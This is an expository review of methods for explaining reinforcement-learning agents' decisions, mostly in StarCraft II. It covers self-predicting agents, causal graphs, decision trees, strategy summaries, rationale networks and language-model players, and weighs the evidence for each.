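The contributions add up to the preference of 0.25. The first weight comes from assuming that the agent's value falls by the square of the damage to its base, so each additional unit of damage lowers the value more than the last. At a damage of $d$ the slope is $-2d$, which goes from −1.6 at 0.80 to −0.4 at 0.20 and averages −1.0.

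With 131 features, the full table would overwhelm most people. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones together. Here the first contribution is enough, because 0.60 is more than the negative total of 0.40. The explanation can be that the agent bought Marines because they would reduce the damage to its top base. If the first contribution had been 0.38, the explanation would also have needed the damage to the enemy's base to exceed 0.40.

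The short version leaves out future income, which is probably why the player wanted to save. The original definition by Juozapaitis and colleagues also includes a second list, the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every item in the first list necessary. In this example, it would contain the lost income. Lin and colleagues use only the first list. When the foil is a person's choice, the second list seems worth keeping because it shows that the agent took the person's reason into account and still decided against it.

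The table also helps the player see where he and the agent disagree. If he thinks the top base would lose only 30% of its health, he disagrees with one of the agent's predictions. Replacing 0.80 with 0.30 would raise the agent's value for saving from 0.30 to 0.85, and the agent would save too. If he accepts the 80% but would still save, he disagrees about how much the damage matters.

### What the Tug-of-War agents learned

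Lin and colleagues trained their agents against a single opponent, a reasonably strong agent that had learned by playing against a pool of other agents. They trained each kind of agent 10 times from scratch. The ESP agent with 17 features consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100%, and its results varied less than those of the agent with 131 features or the ordinary deep Q-learning agents.

One of the ordinary agents had the same two networks as the ESP agent, with 17 numbers passing between them, but it wasn't trained to make those numbers predict anything. It consistently failed to learn with 17 numbers, but learned with 131, though more slowly than the ESP agent. Lin and colleagues suspect that 17 numbers were too narrow a bottleneck. The ESP agent learned despite the same bottleneck, so predicting meaningful features, which helps it explain its decisions, apparently also helped it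 learn to play.

The researchers checked the predictions by taking situations from the agent's own games, trying each action and simulating what followed. The average error fell during training and was small by the end. This is good evidence that the predictions are accurate in situations the agent often reaches, but a human player may create very different ones. The agent with 131 features also made some impossible predictions, such as a negative number of surviving units.

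In the first of the two main examples, the agent has too few Marines to stop an attack by Immortals in the top lane. It chooses to add four Marine buildings and one Baneling building there, rather than ten Marine buildings and one Baneling building in the bottom lane. The agent predicts that Immortals will destroy 80% of its top base if it builds in the bottom lane, and almost none if it builds in the top lane. This difference contributes most to its preference, as an experienced player would expect.

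In the second example, from a game against an unfamiliar opponent, a large army is attacking the bottom lane. The agent has 1,500 minerals, enough to defend, but it buys a single Baneling building and loses the base. Lin and colleagues compared this choice with buying two Marine and four Baneling buildings in the same lane. The explanation showed that the agent predicted the larger purchase would protect the base. But it gave more weight to the damage its own Banelings would do in the top lane later, apparently because it was saving minerals to build more of them.

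According to the explanation, the agent made this mistake because it was too optimistic about the top lane. They think it was too optimistic because its training opponent had never beaten it with an attack like that, and they suggest training against more varied opponents.

In an appendix example, the agent loses another game through the same kind of optimism, investing in the bottom lane while its top base is falling. The agent with 131 features provides a more reassuring example when it buys eight Marine buildings to stop Immortals in the bottom lane. The number of Marines it expects to produce contributes almost nothing to the decision. The largest contribution comes from the expected reduction in the Immortals' damage to its base, so the agent seems to value the Marines for the damage they prevent.

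The researchers chose these few examples and judged them with their own knowledge of the game. Separate tests covered similar explanations with other people. Mirroring a situation is a check that needs less expertise. The researchers did this in a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. Near the right edge of the track, the agent sensibly pushed left to avoid running off the end. In the mirror image, near the left edge, it pushed left again, towards the edge, because it gave too much weight to the angle of the pole. Swapping the lanes in Tug-of-War could reveal similar errors.

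### Are these the agent's real reasons?

Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if its contributions add up to the agent's preference. This requirement is weak by itself because a false explanation can meet it. In the invented example, someone could attribute the whole preference to damage to the enemy's base by giving it a weight of 2.5 and everything else a weight of zero. The contributions would still total 0.25, so this false explanation would count as sound. Integrated gradients do better because their weights come from how the combining function's output changes with each prediction. The agent's design also matters, since its values come only from the predictions.

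The explanation should therefore be faithful to the agent's own calculation, unlike a rationalization. But it can still be wrong about the game, as in the lost bottom lane, where the agent did prefer the small purchase because of what it expected in the top lane. Such an explanation helps someone looking for faults in the agent, but it could mislead someone who wants to learn from the agent, because it doesn't show which predictions to trust.

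An explanation can also be faithful without being very informative. The four features for the weakest base add up to 1, and two of them are for the opponent's bases, so the sum of those two is the agent's chance of winning. A combining function could use only this sum and ignore the damage predictions. The agent would play well, but the only reason it could give for choosing an action would be that the action is more likely to win. This didn't happen in the published examples, which relied mostly on damage, but the training method doesn't prevent it.

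*Prism* (2026) tests whether a concept matters by interfering with it. Its Go-playing agents choose their moves through a limited set of concepts. One experiment replaced the concept for a position with a different one 2,500 times to see how often the move changed. Another disabled a concept by making the agent play a random legal move whenever that concept was active. One agent normally beat the program GnuGo in every game. Disabling a concept that was active in 15.4% of positions cut its win rate to 51.8%, while disabling most of the others changed it by less than five percentage points. A similar test in Tug-of-War could disable one prediction at a time and record how often the agent lost.

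### A strategy without a name

Designers choose the features, so the agent can only give reasons they thought to include. The agent with 17 features has no feature for money. If it saves for a pylon, its explanation can mention only the base damage it expects later or how the game is likely to end. Similarly, an agent that deliberately left one lane weak to lure the enemy there might predict the resulting damage correctly, but it couldn't explain that the move was a trap.

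This limitation is serious when the aim is to explain how an agent differs from people, because the features come from human ideas about the game, and those ideas may fit the agent's most original strategies worst. Lin and colleagues argue that hand-made features are still worth the effort, since the usual alternative is to highlight parts of the agent's input and let people guess what the highlighting means. They also point out that many applications already have suitable features, which seems true of StarCraft, with its health bars and unit counts.

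*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes an algorithm that automates part of choosing an agent's concepts. It picks a small set from a large bank of yes-or-no concepts written by people or a language model. Two situations can have the same concept values but different action values, and the algorithm aims for the set that keeps these differences smallest. In several benchmark tasks and healthcare simulations, the resulting agents did at least as well as agents whose concepts people had picked.

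Raman and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance an agent can lose by using the chosen concepts. If $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in action values between situations that the concepts don't distinguish, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This guarantee is useless for a game as long as Tug-of-War, because with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9999 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the limit is 2 million, when a win is worth 1. The algorithm also can't invent a concept that is missing from the bank. But designers could at least learn from a large $\epsilon$ that the agent treats two situations differently for a reason they have no concept for.

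Another option is to explain a choice through the present situation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the things that contributed to it. A Tug-of-War agent might then point to the Immortals now near its top base, whereas an ESP agent would cite the damage they will do. The framework separates the features that influence an agent's behaviour from those that only help to predict how well it will do. In one example, an agent follows the directions on signs and ignores the distances written on them. The distances don't influence its behaviour, but they can help an observer predict its result.

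### When it happens, and who plays on

An ESP explanation gives the total damage to a base but doesn't show when the damage will come. In the lost game, the attack on the bottom lane was immediate and the payoff in the top lane would come later, and the researchers had to work out for themselves that the agent was saving. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits each generalized value function into a separate prediction for every future step. The method learns the expected total up to each step, then subtracts the previous step's total to find what the agent expects at that step.

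A test of the method used a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel. The predictions showed that with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish by step 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later. The method can also compare the agent's action with a foil, step by step.

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that their predictions are accurate for all actions. The average errors are tiny, but some errors are large for actions that the taxi wouldn't have chosen. For these actions, a predicted probability of dropping off the passenger was wrong by as much as 0.44 on average across ten runs, and one for moving by 0.78. Because these actions serve as foils, an explanation of why the agent rejected a person's choice could occasionally be badly wrong. Their method also learns its predictions alongside a finished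 agent, so it works on existing agents but can't guarantee that the agent used those predictions. An ESP agent could in principle predict each of its features for each wave, but with 17 features and 40 waves, it would need up to 680 predictions per action.

The agent's predictions for a human's choice, like its action values, assume that the agent will make every later decision. An ESP explanation at least makes the effect of this assumption visible. If the agent wouldn't go on to buy the pylon, it would predict a future income closer to 400 than to 800, and the player could see that this was too low for his plan.

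*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) deals with this by turning the user's question into a policy. If someone asks why the agent didn't keep moving right until it reached a wall and then go up, the method raises the values of those actions enough for the agent to follow that route. It then compares the expected consequences with those of the original policy. Lin and colleagues object that simulating the consequences can take a lot of computation or be impossible, and that the result has no connection to how the agent made its decision. They are right that the comparison doesn't give the agent's reasons, but a player who asks about saving for a pylon also wants to know what would have happened if he had carried out his plan.

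Records of human play could provide another answer. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) estimates the total of each reward feature after a football player's action, assuming the players continue to behave as they do in the data. It then weights these totals to get the action's value. A similar method could use StarCraft replays to estimate how much base damage or future income usually follows a particular human choice. Comparing those estimates with an ESP agent's predictions for the same features would show whether the agent expected the human plan to turn out worse than it does for people. But an ESP agent for the full game would first need a list of features that covers far more than two lanes and three unit types.

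## Can a separate model explain an agent that was not built to explain itself?

An embedded self-prediction agent calculates its values from named predictions throughout its training. DeepMind didn't build AlphaStar that way, and retraining it would produce a different agent that behaves differently. To explain an existing agent, researchers often record what it does, fit a second, simpler model to the record, and use that model to explain the agent's decisions. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call this post-hoc explanation. Most methods in their survey mimicked and simplified a complex agent, and few started with a simple one.

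### A causal graph of the game

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, start from the idea that people understand events through causes. Their agent played a cut-down StarCraft II match with nine game variables and four actions, which were building a supply depot, building a barracks, training marines and attacking. (Supply depots raise the limit on army size, and marines train in barracks.)

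Their action influence model starts with a graph drawn by people. Each point is a game variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, and its label names the action that produces the effect. Arrows labelled "train marines" run from the number of depots and the number of barracks to the size of the army, because neither building adds to the army until the player trains marines. Arrows labelled "attack" run from the size of the army to the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The agent earns its reward from these two numbers, so the arrows end there.

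The graph shows which variables matter but not by how much. During the agent's training, the method stores each action with the situations before and after it, then fits a separate equation for each effect. If $S$ is the number of depots, $B$ the number of barracks and $A_n$ the size of the army, the equation for training marines is

$$A_n = F_{\text{train}}(S, B)$$

and the method fits it only to moments when the agent trained marines.

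To answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots allow a larger army, which destroys more units and buildings. Long chains would overwhelm people, so the program includes only the start and end in its answer.

A "why not" question needs a second chain. In the published example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and an army of 22, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. The program uses its equations to estimate a situation in which a barracks would have been the right choice. That situation differs only in having 3 depots, so the program answers that a supply depot is more desirable because the agent will have more depots, and that the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

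A player could reasonably find this explanation unsatisfying. The chain for the barracks ends with the same destroyed units and buildings, so the goal can't explain why the agent preferred the depot. The contrast between one depot and three is the informative part, but the published sentence omits those numbers.

### What 120 viewers learned

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them evenly into four groups. They all watched clips of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. One group got no explanations. Another got statements from an older method, of the form "this action is likely to increase that variable". The other two got answers from the causal graph, one in a short version and the other in a detailed version that broke the actions into smaller steps. The three groups with explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions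 about five clips, and saw the relevant part of a graph beside each answer.

The participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. This tested their mental model of the agent, meaning their idea of how it decides. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so the maximum score was 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
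|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Older method | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, short | 10.90 |

The short causal version did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the older method (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned very little from the clips.

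People rated the short causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying than the older method's explanations, but the difference in ratings for understanding was not significant. Compared with no explanation, only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher. None of the four measures of trust differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case the lack of extra trust was a good result.

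The prediction scores are decent evidence that the explanations helped, but it's less clear that the explanations taught people about the agent rather than about StarCraft. The participants rated their StarCraft experience at about 2 out of 5, and the graph is a good introduction to the game. Someone who learns that marines need barracks can better predict any sensible player. A fairer test would give one group the same graph as a lesson about the rules, without mentioning the agent's reasons.

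### Reasons that look ahead

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this method and acknowledges a serious weakness in it. The equations model the game, not the policy, so the answers explain why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. For example, the answer about the supply depot depends only on the graph and the current numbers, so it would be the same in that situation for an agent that built depots at random.

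The newer method therefore fits a decision tree to the agent's choices. The tree predicts an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the game variables. To keep it readable, the researchers allowed it no more endpoints than the agent had actions. In the StarCraft match, this small tree predicted 97.4% of the agent's actions, compared with at most 94.7% for the earlier equations and 86.0% for a tree of unlimited size.

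The tree gives a better answer to the question about the barracks, because the answer contains a claim about the agent's behaviour that someone could check. In another published example, the agent again builds a supply depot. The tree reaches that choice because the army has no more than 5 units and there are more than 2 barracks (the agent has 3). The program moves the numbers just past the tree's thresholds and finds that with slightly fewer than 2 barracks, the tree would choose to build another barracks.

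The researchers also studied what people include in explanations. They asked 30 people to watch StarCraft agents, predict the next action and write an explanation in their own words, eight times each, and labelled the ideas in the 240 explanations. People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of depots. The next most common idea was a future action that depended on the present one. One person wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second and the second causes a third. For instance, a storm leaves water on the road, the water freezes, and someone slips on the ice.

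People may refer to the future less often when nobody has just asked them to predict it. The participants wrote their explanations on the same page as their predictions, and some seem to have been justifying their guesses. Still, looking ahead makes sense in StarCraft, where players build many things only for what those things make possible later.

A distal explanation adds this later action. A small neural network with a memory learns from the agent's past games which action usually follows in the chain. Suppose someone asks why the agent trained marines instead of building a barracks. Under the earlier method, the explanation is that the agent trained marines to have more units and destroy more of the enemy. The distal version adds that the army is still below 18 units and that training marines will make an attack possible.

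The researchers tested this on 90 people in three scenarios: the cut-down match, a rescue mission, and a task in which a person and an agent had to construct a series of buildings together. In the first two, people predicted the agent's next action, and in the third they chose their own action to support it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal graph | Distal |
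|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 38 | 50 or 53 (the paper gives both) | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Building together | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations worked better than giving no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were significantly better than the causal graph only when people and agents built together. A plausible reason is that a person who knows what the agent will do next can prepare for it. The older causal graph did less well than in the first study. It had no significant advantage over giving no explanation in the rescue or building scenarios, and in the match its advantage was significant on one statistical test but narrowly missed significance on another.

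### Describing whole strategies

Explanations of single actions can miss a pattern that runs through a whole game. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) describe a method for finding these patterns, developed at the research institute SRI International. They tested it on a StarCraft II combat task in which the agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. The agent can attack directly or first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. The best building to capture is the Starport, which provides aircraft that the enemy has no weapons against.

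A program first turns each recorded game into a sequence of yes-or-no features, such as "friendly aircraft are present" or "ground units are advancing on the command centre". It groups games with similar conditions and similar sequences of actions. For each group, it then searches for statements in temporal logic, a formal language for what happens when. One template is

$$\mathsf{F}\big(C \text{ and } \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}_{[0,d;\,r]}(A)\big)$$

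which means that at some point condition $C$ holds, and from the next step the agent does $A$ at least a fraction $r$ of the time for $d$ steps. Another template links an action to the goal it achieves.

Many statements are true of almost any game, so the method looks for those that separate the agent from one that acts at random. If a statement holds in a share $p$ of the agent's games and a smaller share $q$ of the random agent's, its score is

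$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

In one group of games, the agent's units got close to the command centre every time, but the random agent's units also did so in half of its games, so getting close scores only about 0.7. The agent also destroyed the command centre in every game of that group, while the random agent did so in 4% of its games, so destroying it scores 3.35.

To check the method, Sequeira and colleagues wrote an expert agent with known rules, including one to attack the command centre with only its aircraft if it had any. The method found a group of games in which the agent captured the Starport, sent its aircraft to the command centre and left its ground units where they were. Other groups contained direct attacks and games in which the agent mostly stayed still, which also matched the rules. But the rules were easier to recover because the researchers had used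 them to help choose the 51 features, which they couldn't do for an agent with an unfamiliar strategy.

Sequeira and colleagues also applied the method to a trained agent that destroyed the command centre in only 13% of its games, compared with 52% for the expert. In one group, it used the Starport strategy too. In the largest group, it often captured or attacked a building and then wandered around the middle of the map. The method found no purpose for the wandering, which they took as a sign of indecision. They may be right, but the agent could have had a purpose that none of the features described.

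*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the actions of a team of StarCraft agents with a neural network modelled on episodic memory, the memory of particular events. The network stores the team's actions in order, merges similar events and drops repetitions. In one scenario, four siege tanks had to defeat the enemy units and pass through strategic points to reach a target. The method reduced a winning game of 254 steps to a table of 26 entries. The table shows the tanks moving mostly north and east and attacking enemies 1, 2, 0 and 3 in that order, with some tanks moving on while others wait.

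People who watched the games with and without these summaries gave favourable ratings, with overall agreement of 86.67% for a simpler scenario and 83.33% for this one. Wai and colleagues didn't report how many people took part or test whether anyone could predict the team's behaviour. The table describes what the tanks did but doesn't give a reason for attacking enemy 1 first.

### Using the same methods on human games

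These summaries could help compare agents with people because they need only a record of play. Sequeira and colleagues write that their method can describe any agent, whether or not it learned its policy, so it should be able to describe a person too. A comparison with a person might resemble their results for the two artificial agents. Both agents used aircraft from the Starport, but the expert sent them straight at the command centre, while the trained agent more often told them to fight whatever they met on the way.

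It would be more direct to replace the random agent's games with human games. The method would then look for statements that are true of the agent much more often than of people. If the ground units waited while the aircraft attacked in 90% of the agent's games and 30% of people's, the statement describing this would score about 0.79. If the agent and people both used aircraft in 95% of games, the statement that they use aircraft would score zero and drop out. Swapping the two sets of games would show what people do and the agent doesn't.

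Neither group used human replays in these papers, though others may have done so since. Making descriptions of human and agent play comparable would take some work. People would have to play the same combat scenarios as the agent, or apparent differences in strategy might only reflect different starting positions. The agent in SRI's task gives one order to all its units of a type and picks destinations from a coarse grid, whereas people can split a group and click anywhere. Features based on movement would therefore carry over fairly easily, but features based on orders would need to be translated. Full StarCraft matches would also require features for the economy and scouting.

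Wai and colleagues' summaries would be harder to compare because they list compass directions and enemy numbers. Two players can carry out the same plan while moving in different directions and attacking equivalent enemies in a different order, so their summaries would contain many differences that don't matter.

### CAMEL and human-machine teams

Charles River Analytics, a research contractor, led another project in DARPA's explainable AI programme. Its system, CAMEL, explains an agent after the game so that a human teammate can learn when to rely on the agent. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes a custom StarCraft II map where a squad of marines defends a central base. A person can control the squad or let the agent control it.

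CAMEL first converts the game into variables that people understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. From several hundred of the agent's games, it learns a model of how these variables relate to the agent's actions. It then uses the model to look for a change in the variables that would have changed the agent's action. An explanation might be that the agent would have moved to a certain location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. In an example from Charles River Analytics, someone asks why the agent attacked, and the answer is that it would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50% higher.

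According to XAITK, the model was over 99% accurate on data it hadn't trained on. That figure would mean less if the training and test data included moments from the same games, since neighbouring moments are nearly identical. Charles River Analytics also says CAMEL increased users' trust and acceptance, but the trust result it cites comes from classifying images of pedestrians. The company's contract was worth close to $8 million. Both accounts are product descriptions, not scientific papers.

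Published studies of similar methods only partly support the claims. Madumal and colleagues found that causal explanations of a StarCraft agent improved people's predictions but did not significantly increase their trust. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) tested another system that explains decisions by describing what would have changed them. Teams of people and agents performed 16.9% better with it than with a baseline method in a StarCraft II unit-control task, though only 14 people took part. These results make it plausible that CAMEL helps teammates, but they come from different systems, so they can't confirm CAMEL's accuracy or its effect on trust.

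### Does the model have the agent's reasons?

A separate model can predict an agent's actions and still be wrong about why it takes them. Suppose an agent always attacks six minutes into the game, when it usually has about 18 marines. A decision tree could predict nearly every attack from the size of the army. The tree would wrongly attribute the attacks to army size, when the agent was using only the game time. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticizes widely used explanation tools in general for blurring the line between correlation and causation.

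High accuracy is even less reassuring when the question is how an agent differs from people. A tree that predicts 97.4% of actions gets about 26 wrong in every 1,000. If 20 of those 1,000 actions are moves no human would make, the tree could miss all 20 and still be 97.4% accurate. People will ask about these unusual moves, and a small tree is probably worst at predicting them.

Wu and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with reinforcement learning, and three complained that their explanation models were superficial. One had replaced a neural network with decision trees and got explanations such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B", which were obviously wrong when the units did something more sophisticated.

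Like the features of an embedded self-prediction agent, the graph limits explanations to reasons that its designers thought of. In the cut-down match, every chain ends in destroyed units or buildings. If the agent had learned to build depots to block a path, the graph would still explain them as a way to get a larger army. The distal method also uses the graph to filter out reasons that aren't on the causal chain for an action. In one published example, the tree chose a supply depot based on the size of the army and the number of barracks, but the final explanation mentioned only the army because the number of barracks wasn't on the chain for a depot. This filter is a sensible way to remove accidental patterns, but if the agent did rely on the number of barracks, it removed a true reason because that reason didn't fit a graph designed by humans.

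Testing the original agent could catch many of these mistakes. If, according to the tree, the agent would have built a barracks if it had fewer of them, someone can give the agent that situation and see what it does. Wu and colleagues build their explanations this way. They remove an object from what the agent observes and check whether its decision changes, so the answer comes from the agent's own policy. The altered situation should be one that could occur in the game, because the agent's reaction to an impossible one may reveal little about its normal decisions.

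### The case for a separate model

The strongest practical argument for using a separate model is that it doesn't restrict how the agent works. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* briefly discusses the arguments for and against this approach.

The 2018 survey notes that this approach works with whichever AI technique currently performs best, but that the explanation inherently differs from how the system operates. Puiutta and Veith also note that post-hoc methods usually leave the original agent's accuracy intact. For an agent like AlphaStar, which plays at Grandmaster level, the alternative might be a weaker agent with better explanations.

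Madumal and colleagues also argue that an approximate model can be good enough. People don't need exact equations to understand why a player builds depots before training more marines, and the direction of most causes in StarCraft is easy to write down and check against data. Their participants did predict the agent better. This is a good defence when the aim is to help people anticipate an agent, but it doesn't answer the objection about reasons, since a person can predict the six-minute attack while misunderstanding the reasons for it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also acknowledges that drawing the graph by hand may become infeasible for larger games.

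Separate models make it easier to compare agents with people, because researchers can fit the same kind of tree to human replays and to an agent's games. They can't rebuild a human player to calculate values from named predictions, as they can with a specially designed agent. If the trees predicted that the agent would attack at 18 marines and humans at 12, researchers could test this difference by giving both the agent and some players a situation with 15 marines, keeping the time on the clock the same, and seeing who attacks.

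## Can an agent be trained to explain itself in words?

An explanation from a decision tree can only refer to the tree's variables, such as whether the army has fewer than 18 units. A person explaining a move can also mention a bluff, a worry or a plan for later. To get explanations in ordinary language, researchers have trained networks to imitate what players say, had language models write down their reasons as they play, and rewarded explanations that help a listener.

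### Imitating the reasons people give

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a network to explain moves in the arcade game Frogger "as if a human had performed the behavior". They acknowledged that these reasons were made up, but hoped they would still be useful. People also make up plausible reasons when pressed, because they often can't say exactly why they did something, and listeners still get some insight from those reasons.

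The researchers had only 225 explained moves from 12 players, so they wrote a grammar that produced similar sentences and trained the network on those. The grammar assigned a rule to each combination of situation and move. On new cases, the network's sentences matched that rule between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched about 17% to 20% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the researchers' grammar, so they don't show whether a sentence gave the agent's reason.

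Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, used real speech instead. Their version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after every move and switched on the player's microphone, because someone who talks over a moving game may be describing the last move or the next one. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the transcript immediately or during a replay at the end. Sixty people explained more than 2,000 moves this way.

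The network learned to translate a description of the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the remaining lives into a sentence. One version received only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog, and another received the whole board.

In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations. One came from the network, one was picked at random from the players' recordings, and one was the human explanation that three researchers had agreed was best. People rated the network's explanations well above the random ones and below the best human ones. The researchers acknowledge that a random explanation is easy to beat. In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. The whole-board version gave more people confidence in the agent, by 48 to 15, and was also preferred for explaining mistakes and unexpected actions.

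Human players made all the moves in these videos, so the studies don't show how well the network explains a move that a person wouldn't make. The participants also tended to find an explanation more understandable if they could relate to it. One of them asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Whether viewers can relate to an explanation is a poor standard for an agent whose decisions differ from people's, because the agent's real reason may be one the viewer would never give.

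The preference for the whole-board version is also a reason for caution. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a reinforcement learning agent could play Frogger well while seeing only a small window around the frog. The whole-board network could attribute such an agent's move to a log that the agent had never observed, and people might prefer that explanation to a true one.

In StarCraft, the same method would have a serious problem explaining moves that people rarely make. Suppose a network learns from thousands of players' comments, and those who built Stalkers mostly said they wanted mobile units. AlphaStar then builds Stalkers against Immortals, which hardly any of these players did. The network can only draw on the most similar human cases, so it will probably write that Stalkers are mobile. It won't mention that the plan depends on controlling three groups at once, because no player had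 that reason. The explanation makes the decision sound human and leaves out the difference that the person asked about. More recordings wouldn't help much, since people would still rarely make the move.

The network also receives no information about how the agent reached its decision, so two agents that make the same move in the same situation for different reasons get the same explanation. I expect such a network to be more useful for explaining what a human would have done instead. When a player would have saved for a second base and the agent bought Marines, a network trained on players' speech could give a typical human reason for saving.

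Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rationales like these don't guarantee faithfulness. Their method learns from the agent's own training. For each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase, a separate network learns how strongly that source bears on each action. If $r_c$ is the reward from source $c$, the network learns

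$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

When someone asks why the agent went down instead of up, a program simulates both routes and compares these influences. It then fills in a template to produce an explanation such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". People who received these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who received other standard types of explanation.

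The formula has a weakness because each network's values rest on the assumption that the agent will head for that network's own source of reward. The same assumption made an earlier agent walk into a wall between the gold and the treasure. It doesn't harm the agent's play here, because the agent doesn't use these networks. But it can make the explanations misleading, since a high value for the stairs means that the agent could easily reach them, while "I fear falling" suggests that it expected to fall.

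### Language models that play StarCraft

A language model can write its reasons before it chooses an action. Each piece of text it produces depends on the text before it, so the reasons can influence the choice. An explanation that a network produces after a move cannot influence that move.

Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, built an environment called TextStarCraft II that lets language models play full games through text. It works in a cycle:

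1. A program describes the game in words and numbers, covering resources, units, buildings, work in progress, research and visible enemies.
2. Simple rules shorten each description, and the model receives several of them at once, because it is too slow to respond to every moment of the game.
3. The model writes an overview of the situation, an analysis of both sides' strategies, some suggestions and a list of decisions, such as building a photon cannon (a defensive turret).
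4. Another program picks out the decisions and puts them in a queue. Scripts choose where buildings go and which enemies the units attack.

The model therefore handles macro, and the scripts handle micro. The built-in opponent has ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheat. Against level 5, GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 won 11 and Claude 2.1 won 3, though these models are now old. At the same level, GPT-3.5 won 50% of its games with a prompt that took it through the full analysis and none with a simpler prompt. Writing out the analysis may well have helped it play, but that doesn't show that any particular reason it gave was true.

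Ma and colleagues use selected logs to argue that the model's decisions are easier to interpret than AlphaStar's. In one log, the model identifies an enemy Roach Warren, the building Zerg players need to produce Roaches. It then predicts an early attack and decides to build a photon cannon and a shield battery. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a game in which AlphaStar didn't prepare for an attack by flying units called Oracles.

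The log is easy to follow, and the decision makes sense. But the model may have built the defences out of habit, and the logs can't show whether it would have built them without the Roach Warren. The comparison with AlphaStar is also uneven, since AlphaStar was by far the stronger player. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so conventional reasons are the easiest for them to produce, whatever caused the decision.

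Another experiment gives some reason for doubt. The researchers trained smaller models on GPT-3.5's games but removed the written reasoning to save computing power. One of these models won 9 of 20 games at level 5, compared with 11 for GPT-3.5. Most of the playing strength apparently survived without the written reasoning, although the smaller model could have learned some of that reasoning from the decisions themselves. The only model that played against people was also one of these smaller models, so its opponents couldn't have asked it for its reasons. It lost all ten games to a professional and all ten to a Grandmaster, split ten with a player in the Gold league, and won all ten against a beginner.

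### Plans that control the actions

Several later projects changed the game environment or the way the model makes decisions. *Orak* (2025) pauses StarCraft II while the model responds, which removes much of the time pressure. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) offers all three races, detailed unit commands and matches between agents. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) combines a strategic planner with agents that imitate play, and *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) adds a memory of past experience.

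*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is more relevant to explanation, because its written plans restrict what it can do. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer language model, writes a plan about once a minute. A fast model called JEV picks each action from a list, usually in under half a second. Ordinary code removes options that conflict with the plan. If the plan is to save for a second base, for instance, the code can hide less important purchases until there is enough money.

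The system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the hardest level without cheating, and lost its one game at level 8. An earlier version with JEV alone failed to beat level 2 within 20 minutes. It never built a second base because the list included only things it could afford. A base costs 400 minerals, and JEV spent its money so steadily that it never had more than 335.

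In one of the level 7 wins, the plan at 1:34 was to "Start the natural around 19 workers before filling army ceilings". (The "natural" is the closest site for a second base.) At 2:56 the player had 400 minerals, and within a second JEV ordered the base. If someone asked why the agent hadn't bought more soldiers just before that, "it was saving for a second base" would be a good answer, because the code enforces the saving. The plan was an imperfect record, though, because JEV had 22 workers rather than 19 when it ordered the base.

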